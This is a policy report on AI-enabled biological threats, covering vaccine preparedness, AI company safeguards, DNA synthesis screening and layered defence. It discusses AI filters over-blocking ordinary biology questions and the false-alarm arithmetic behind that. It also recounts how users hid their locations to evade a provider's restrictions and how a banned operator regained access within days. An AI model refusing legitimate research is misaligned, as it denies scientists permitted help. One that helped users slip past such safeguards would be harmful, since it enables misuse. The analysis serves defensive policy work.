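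Preparing the slow steps in advance mostly requires contracts and staff. CEPI is putting up to $8.2 million more into a West African network of "warm" trial sites, which keep trained staff and equipment ready between outbreaks, according to allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major American hospitals to do the same under advance contracts. They also propose a reserve of biotechnology companies modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies. Armed forces have factories, laboratories and transport, and the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) announces a joint study with CEPI and RAND Europe on how they could support the 100-day goal.

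American vaccine policy has moved the other way. The government cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). CEPI replaced $54.3 million of it, less than 8%, to keep late-stage development going. The vaccine targets the same kind of virus that Panjabi had to assess in 2023.

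### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 Britain announced a laboratory that will apply the most advanced AI to biological defence. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, an official description carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, presents it as an independent non-profit that will first work on early detection and on developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government is giving it £100 million, and CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports another £65 million for developing countermeasures.

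The companies' contributions have a larger nominal value. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British start-up Basecamp Research will join research projects. Credits cost a company less than their list price, and they can't be used to buy freezers or hire nurses. Anthropic's maximum contribution is worth about $134 million, roughly 1% of its operating expenses last year.

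The lab's first tasks include the design work that AI already does well. Its most useful connection may be to the medicines regulator, because clear rules for AI-designed medicines could shorten the approval of a new vaccine. The lab will help the regulator develop those rules and prepare with it for health emergencies. The lab also depends on American models, so another order like the mid-2026 suspension of foreign nationals' access could cut off British scientists during a pandemic.

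### Attribution and communication

Doctors treat patients the same way whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory, but other decisions depend on its origin. If the outbreak was deliberate, a second release may follow, and a government may want to retaliate or shut down the attackers' supplies. In the script of the Munich exercise, investigators named the group within a month of the first move, whereas the FBI did not close its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters until 2010.

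AI may make investigators' work harder, because they often look for traces of a particular laboratory's methods, and an AI-designed genome may carry none that they recognise. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn FELIX, a US intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service with a reference library of such signs. Britain has formed a network of forensic laboratories, which it expects to declare ready for initial operation in 2027. It has also worked with Canadian partners to run a first computer-based exercise in spotting engineered organisms.

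Public communication has to allow for uncertainty about the cause of an outbreak as well as about the disease. Police may want to hold back details that doctors want to publish, so a plan should specify who decides. Richard Hatchett, who leads CEPI, warned in February 2026 that growing hostility to vaccines could reduce uptake in a future pandemic. Faster vaccine design can't make up for people refusing to be vaccinated. British health officials get some practice from ordinary outbreaks. During measles, meningitis, hantavirus and Ebola incidents in the past year, they aimed messages at affected areas and offered vaccination to some people who might have been exposed.

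### Whether a strong response deters attackers

Governments usually try to deter attacks by denial (stopping an enemy from getting a weapon or achieving anything with it) or by punishment (threatening retaliation). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think both are too weak to deter biological attacks, because investigators may take a long time to identify an attacker, who may be a small group with no territory to strike. They propose deterrence by resilience, in which a country limits the damage and recovers quickly, so that an attacker has less confidence that an attack will succeed, spread or bring any advantage.

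The idea overlaps with denial, which they define to include frustrating the attacker's aims, but it puts more of the effort into the weeks after a release. They still support restriction, and six of the 22 main recommendations in their summary concern prevention, including binding rules for advanced AI models, though they are sceptical that global limits will hold.

The argument works best against a state with a limited aim. Suppose a government wants to disable an enemy's army for a month before an invasion. If that army can identify the agent within a day and keep fighting, the attack brings little benefit and still risks retaliation. In support of their own strategy, US Army officials say that showing the Army can operate through an outbreak might discourage a biological attack.

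Preparedness is a weak deterrent to people who want as many deaths as possible. The fictional attackers in the Munich exercise had apocalyptic goals and expected to survive on a self-sufficient compound. They would still have had reason to attack if the expected toll had fallen from 60 million to six million. Someone who wants fear and publicity may also be satisfied with few deaths, since the anthrax letters alarmed a whole country. Attackers who misjudge their own abilities may misjudge the defences as well, and nobody can deter an accidental release.

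There is little evidence that strong defences have deterred attackers so far. CGSR (2026), the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports from a workshop that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". Technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak, while the taboo against such weapons may be stronger than people assume. If the taboo is the main reason attacks have been so rare, better hospitals will deter few attackers. They would still save lives in any epidemic, so the case for building them does not rest on deterrence.

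### What AI companies have planned

In an emergency, only AI companies can report suspicious use of their models, cut off the user, and lend the models to defenders. They have begun doing all three in ordinary times. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had found five cases of biological misuse. Kaelber says these users hid which countries they were in while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. One was studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended its own help but did not remove any materials the users already had or stop them from using other companies' models.

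AI companies are increasingly sharing their models and expertise with governments and scientists. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April 2026, and a month later began a programme that sponsors vetted developers of pandemic defences and gives government partners access, according to the Hindustan Times. Its June action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, argues that societies must build resilience faster than AI raises the risk. Anthropic began opening more of its biological capabilities to vetted life scientists in September. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

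These programmes are mainly about research and access before an outbreak. The White House accord leaves the decision to act with each company, and the official description of the British lab sets no rules for a crisis. Neither gives the public answers to several questions that a hospital's emergency plan would cover:

- How many hours after spotting a suspected plot must a company call the authorities, and which ones?
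- Will it warn rival companies about a user it has banned?
- Who can order a model offline, and do vaccine designers keep their access if that happens?
- Who gets computing power first when every health ministry asks at once?

The third question is the hardest. A company that discovers during a pandemic that attackers used its model will face pressure to withdraw it, even though scientists may be using the same model to design a treatment. The obvious solution is to vet those scientists beforehand, so that the company can close the model to everyone else within minutes.

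### Obstacles to carrying out the plans

RAND and Helena, an organisation that works on global problems, held two workshops in Washington in 2026 on turning such ideas into practice. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first, held in January. Its 22 participants, who included AI researchers, industry leaders and ethicists, worked in small teams to devise safeguards and list how each might fail. In May, 15 policy specialists turned the results into implementation plans that set out measures of success, resources and responsible parties. RAND's account of the May meeting emphasises dependencies, trade-offs and coordination problems, and the proposals described above involve many of each.

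An emergency vaccine trial cannot start until it has volunteers, trained staff, a regulator's approval and a batch of doses. A government that funds trial sites but not early manufacturing may not be able to start any sooner. The Harvard proposals for an emergency trials authority and an automatic fund would first need action by Congress.

Restricting AI models can also hinder defenders. The first safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions, so a vaccine researcher could lose the model's help along with an attacker. An update in August cut the false blocks by about 85%.

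Coordination is difficult because the evidence of an attack may be scattered among hospitals, farms, police forces and intelligence agencies. Britain has started by listing what its government already knows. Its index covers 49 sets of pathogen data, and officials plan to add more than 70. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would make the American departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Health jointly responsible for protecting the biotechnology industry. Each has expertise that the others lack, but sharing the job could recreate the confusion about leadership that Crimson Contagion exposed.

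### Agents designed to defeat the defences

An attacker who knows what a country has stockpiled could try to make something that the stockpile does not treat. Kaelber lists evading existing drugs among the changes that AI tools already help people make, and the Munich scriptwriters gave their virus the ability to overcome existing immunity.

Kaelber replies that these tools still start from known viruses. The AI-designed phages that worked all closely resembled an existing one, so defenders would probably recognise the family and could start from what they know about it. But a small genetic change can be enough to make a particular drug fail, so this argument supports research on whole virus families more than stockpiling one drug.

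Varied defences offer better protection. CEPI is backing five Ebola vaccine candidates that use different technologies, according to its *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). One change to the virus is less likely to defeat them all. Masks and clean air work regardless of which drugs an attacker has studied. If someone does defeat a vaccine, AI can help to redesign it quickly, but a full set of new trials would take up most of the time saved. CEPI is therefore giving regulators data on how its vaccine platforms perform, so that they can assess a new version faster.

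Defences deter attackers only if the attackers know about them, so a government that wants to deter attacks cannot keep all its defences secret. It can publish how fast it detects outbreaks and how many doses its factories can make, while keeping secret which drugs it holds and which diseases it cannot treat.

### Who gets the vaccines last

Poorer countries waited longest for Covid-19 vaccines, and they could wait longest again even under a faster system. The Trump administration has ended American funding for Gavi, which helps buy vaccines for the world's poorest countries. CEPI wants $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031 and still has to raise $2.5 billion.

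CEPI's main response is to spread manufacturing capacity across several regions. Its plan would secure access to factories that could make one to two billion doses, enough to give one dose to between an eighth and a quarter of the world's people. It is also giving up to $16.5 million to Minapharm, an Egyptian company, for one of the five Ebola vaccines, with the first human trial expected in Africa. That sum is small compared with the cost of a large vaccine programme, and a trial in Africa does not guarantee that Africans will receive the vaccine.

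Rich countries have a selfish reason to help poorer ones prepare, because an attacker who wants to start a pandemic can release a virus wherever surveillance is weakest, and air travel can spread it from there. That reason is stronger for funding detection than for sharing vaccines. A government that pays for sequencing in Kinshasa gets an earlier warning, but one that sends doses there has fewer left for its own voters, and in 2021 many governments kept their doses. Vaccine factories in poorer regions would help because governments there could decide who gets the first doses.

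## What restriction has achieved in practice

Restriction is harder to judge than preparedness. When Covid-19 tested preparedness, anyone could see which countries had tests and contact tracers, but an attacker who gives up after a refusal does not announce it. A year without attacks could mean that safeguards worked or that nobody tried. The experts in the July 2025 forecasting study predicted that two safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk. Most of the evidence since then is indirect. Companies disclose some of what they caught, and outsiders can check whom each rule covers.

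### Company thresholds and model safeguards

The largest AI companies tie their strictest safeguards to capability thresholds. Each company defines which abilities would count as dangerous, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests each new model before release. It adds safeguards to any model that reaches the threshold, as OpenAI did when it classed the GPT-5.6 family as "High" risk.

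Restriction is hardest to decide on when a model's tests give no clear answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a skilled user with dangerous research. Their filters therefore mainly targeted information that might help novices recreate known weapons. Anthropic can no longer rule out that its newest models would help a skilled user, so it has restricted them more tightly without proof that they are dangerous. Getting proof would require a laboratory trial, and the results of the Active Site trial came out six months after its last session.

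Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a classifier, a separate AI system, blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. Staff investigate suspicious accounts and close them. Companies also withhold some abilities from the general public. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in making drugs, but Axios reported that Anthropic's most capable model did not offer protein design on general access. The Frontier Model Forum describes such layers of protection as the usual approach among developers, but says many of them need more research into how well they work.

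American law does little to hold companies to their thresholds. The Belfer Center calls the companies' frameworks useful but voluntary, unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. The United States has no comprehensive federal rules requiring outside audits, incident reports or pre-release reviews. A company could therefore loosen its threshold when a rival releases a stronger model. None of these safeguards binds someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

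### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence that people may have misused its platform for biological weapons development. The users in the five biological cases hid their locations because Anthropic does not offer its service there. They were working scientists, and Anthropic writes that "we do not assert that they intended harm", since the same research could lead to vaccines or painkillers.

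| Subject of the research | What the safeguards did | What the user still got |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | The classifier blocked the original requests, and Anthropic banned the accounts | Later, help with editing research documents |
| Bird flu in mammals | The classifier blocked the work on stronger models | Weeks of help from two weak models |
| The virus group that includes smallpox | Nothing, because the request was about weakening a virus | A full draft of a grant application in about an hour |
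| Animal venoms as possible painkillers | Very little until Anthropic banned the account for its location | Help with a database and design software |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Very little until Anthropic banned the account for its location | Help with computer design and progress reports |

The classifier worked best on the subjects its makers designed it for. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with models that Anthropic estimates could do little more than clerical work and basic study design. This is the clearest recorded benefit of model safeguards. A user limited to an older model is in much the same position as one waiting for open-weight models to catch up. However, nobody outside the company has checked Anthropic's estimate of the older models' abilities.

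Account bans achieved less. Anthropic closed the accounts in the chikungunya case in May 2026, but the operator of the service behind them returned within days.

In the other three cases, the safeguards mostly let the work through by design. Anthropic built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were specialists, some of whom were studying new compounds. The company concludes that a filter cannot reliably detect intent in highly technical work, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it runs a vetted programme, but the cases support it.

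### What detected cases reveal about undetected ones

Five known cases are not enough to estimate the rate of misuse without knowing how likely Anthropic was to notice each one. They would imply about ten such users in total if Anthropic notices half of them, and about a hundred if it notices one in twenty. A longer list next year could reflect more misuse or better detection.

The five are also an unusual sample. Anthropic banned two of the accounts on the basis of location, a rule that a user at an ordinary university in a permitted country would not have broken. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That kind of search would not find a lone attacker with no institution. Anthropic also does not see what people do with other companies'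 models, and a lack of reports from those companies does not show that they have nothing to report.

To estimate how many suspicious users it misses, a company could use a method ecologists use to count fish. It would run two separate kinds of detection over the same month and see how often both find the same user. Suppose a content filter finds 20 suspicious users, a check of account details finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The account check found six of the filter's 20, or 30%. If its 15 users are also 30% of all suspicious users, the total is 50. The two methods found 29 different people, so they missed about 21.

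The estimate assumes that users who evade one method are no more likely to evade the other. Careful users will tend to evade both, so the true number would probably be higher than 50. A government would learn more from even a rough lower bound like this than from a list of striking examples.

The cases are stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that AI has something to offer specialists. Skilled scientists working on dangerous pathogens wanted American AI models enough to disguise themselves to get access. This shows demand for help, but it is much weaker evidence of how much danger the help added.

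### False alarms

Filters block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. Because harmless requests are so much more common, even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose a company handles a million conversations about biology in a month, ten of them dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop nine dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Cutting false blocks by 85%, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in August, would leave about 1,500, or 167 for every dangerous conversation stopped.

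The company could loosen the filter further, but then more of the ten would get through. To reduce both errors at once, it needs better information, and knowing who the user is may help more than analyzing the same words again.

Scientists blocked from using AI can lose a good deal. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The project tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of the ingredients for a standard protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. Restrictions by country are even less selective. Most of the 35 efforts in Anthropic's search were ordinary science, and its location rules shut out those researchers along with the worrying ones.

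### Managed access to biological design tools

Participants in the Munich exercise rated managed access the most promising of six measures. It suits a tool that runs on its developer's own servers, where the developer can refuse users or withdraw their access later, but it comes too late for the many leading design tools that people have already downloaded.

Restriction also has to reach developers outside the big AI companies. Kaelber's article in War on the Rocks says the most important AI tools for designing biological products are specialised models, which cost a fraction of what a leading chatbot costs to build. He doubts that strengthening safeguards on the big companies' models, or slowing their development, would hold back biological threats the way it might hold back cyberattacks. A university group that publishes a design tool may have no staff to check applications for access,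 so managed access would need funding for that work.

Two other ideas would build protection into the tools. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), by researchers at RAND, lists filters on the inputs and outputs of design tools among its priorities. Such a filter would compare a design with known dangers, so it would not depend on the user's purpose. The other idea is to keep AI agents from operating the tools for people who lack the skill to use them. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues tested software barriers of this kind in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (2026) and found them ineffective against today's agents. Checking the person who wants access looks more promising than trying to detect AI agents.

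### Controls on training data

A model that has never seen data on dangerous pathogens should be worse at designing them. King and colleagues therefore kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of their models' training data, and the models could still design working phages.

The benefit of restriction is harder to establish, because when one team holds back, others need not do the same. The Belfer Center describes three linked public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, that hold viral genomes, often with the host, place and date of each sample. Researchers use them to follow outbreaks and design vaccines. Closing the databases would hinder that work, and copies of the existing data would still circulate.

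Proposals therefore concentrate on new data. One scheme sorts pathogen data into levels by how much each type would help to train a dangerous model, with stricter rules for the data that would help most. The reasoning is that computing power and code are now so widely available that data may be one of the few things that can still be controlled. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that governments could fund large projects to produce the data needed for cures, while giving only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most open to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private for commercial reasons. Tiered access to public pathogen data is still mostly a proposal, so its results can't yet be judged.

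### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening has a longer history. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how a supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening procedure.

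Kaelber explains that synthetic DNA is a good place to intervene because it is the only one of the needed supplies that points to a particular virus. Hospitals and industry routinely buy the cells and enzymes needed to grow a virus, and an inspector could not tell from an invoice what the buyer planned to do with them.

Gammack calls the screening of DNA orders largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, and a competitor that skips it can win the customer. In June 2026 researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Kaelber notes that the heads of the largest AI companies also signed such a letter. Their support appears sincere, and it costs them little because DNA companies would do the work.

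Screening software needs constant repair. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found a gap in the programs that suppliers use, and the software's makers released fixes before the paper appeared. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the designs the software missed would be dangerous. Restriction worked well here because friendly researchers found the flaw and reported it before publishing. But a supplier that passed a test last year may fail one now. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences cannot keep up once people can design new organisms fairly easily.

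The alternative is to judge a DNA sequence by what it does, which is much harder. American rules were due to move in that direction on 13 October 2026, but eleven days earlier the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines would screen both orders and customers, 90% of providers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, then with 80% screening, 72% of suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order and 28% would fill it.

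Whether 72% is good enough depends on what suppliers do after refusing an order, because incomplete screening is much more valuable when they also report the order to the police. If a supplier only declines, the buyer can try another. If it also reports the order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of starting an investigation on the first attempt.

### The American rules of November 2026

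In April 2024 the United States made screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. An executive order of 5 May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the screening framework, according to the page on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* kept by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The replacement, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

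The new U.S. policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another organisation, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that suppliers checked each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, under the old framework. The new policy covers every order of 50 nucleotides or more.

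| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Mostly suppliers' own statements | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the screening services and tests suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

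Suppliers must verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to be careful, and perhaps to be stricter than the policy requires.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so its results are still to come. *Science* reported that biosecurity experts had given the rules "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* article, includes some of their views. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he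 found some of its key wording vague and doubted that the length threshold would stop a determined buyer. He also expected the policy to create a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers.

The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. According to its text, agencies should carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no means of enforcing this. The rule therefore binds the buyers the government already knows best. Those buyers could still be dangerous, since the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist in an Army laboratory. But the policy would affect a lone attacker with no grant only if suppliers chose to screen all their customers. Esvelt hopes that they will, though companies that sell only to private customers have little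 reason to do so.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to other gaps. The policy applies only in the United States, it covers new synthesisers but only encourages makers to take back old ones, and synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She regards screening as one tool among many and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The policy requires NIST to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify the screening services and test the suppliers, but only "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted that the money would arrive in time. A later president could also rewrite the policy, because Congress did not pass it.

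NTI, which has campaigned for screening for years, wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. California is considering its own bill, which Gammack welcomes, though he warns that buyers could easily get round a patchwork of state rules. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) compares the American effort with parallel ones in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. That could work for large exporters, but suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive.

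### RAND's nine measures

In August, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) recommended combining nine measures, because each restriction has known gaps. Guerra, its lead author, said in an October podcast that no single measure is "bulletproof", but that together they put obstacles along the whole path to an attack. The measures have four aims, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists as access restriction, precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response.

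| Aim | How it reduces the danger | Restriction or preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | Limits who can use the riskiest AI tools and biological data | Restriction |
| Precursor screening | Keeps the materials for a weapon from attackers | Restriction |
| Misuse detection | Finds signs of a plot early enough to stop it | Mostly restriction |
| Deterrence and response | Discourages attacks and limits the damage, partly through public health preparedness | Mostly preparedness |

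The strategy leans towards restriction partly because it aims to prevent a disaster at least ten times the scale of Covid-19. Guerra puts confirmed Covid-19 deaths at about seven million, so such a disaster would kill at least 70 million people, 28 times as many as the average epidemic in Righetti's model. Few health services could cope with an attack of that size, which makes prevention more attractive. A good response could do more against smaller attacks, which forecasters think are more likely.

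Axios reports that RAND presents public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. This understates its value, since vaccines and masks would save lives even if they deterred no one. RAND's *Managing Risks, Preserving Progress* (2026) lists Longview and a trust advised by Coefficient Giving among the donors that helped fund it. Both fund efforts to prevent global catastrophes. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

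### Whether the layers multiply

If a country had four restrictions, and each independently stopped half of all attempts, about 6% of attempts (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) would get past all four.

Now suppose that attackers differ in skill. Half are unskilled, and each restriction stops 80% of them. The other half are skilled, and each restriction stops only 20%. Each layer still stops half of all attempts on average, so separate tests of the four would give the same results as before. But the share that gets past all four is

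0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 20.6%

This is more than three times the first figure, and nearly all the attackers who get through are skilled. The protection from each layer does not multiply fully, because the same people tend to defeat every layer.

A response system is different because masks and hospital beds work about as well whether the attacker was a professor or an amateur. Suppose the country replaces its fourth restriction with a response that halves the deaths in every attack, and that all successful attacks would otherwise be equally deadly.

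| Expected deaths, as a share of deaths with no defences | All attackers alike | Skilled and unskilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Four restrictions | 6% | 21% |
| Three restrictions and a response | 6% | 13% |

With attackers of mixed skill, the swap cuts expected deaths by more than a third, even though the new layer is no stronger than the one it replaced. The gain would be smaller if skilled attackers also chose agents that the country's drugs could not treat. It would be larger if a fourth restriction mostly stopped people the first three had already stopped.

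Real restrictions share other weak points. Someone who uses a capable open-weight model avoids refusals, classifiers, account bans and vetting all at once. Suppliers that rely on the same screening software will miss the same sequences. NIST has tested AI models for national security risks and, under the new policy, will oversee DNA screening, so a cut to its budget could weaken both.

Layers can also strengthen one another if the people who run them share what they find. If a DNA company's report led an AI company to recheck the same person's account, an attacker flagged by one company would face tougher checks elsewhere. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with governments and the other affected AI companies, but the operator regained access within days. Warnings therefore have to go out faster or reach more of the companies that sell access.
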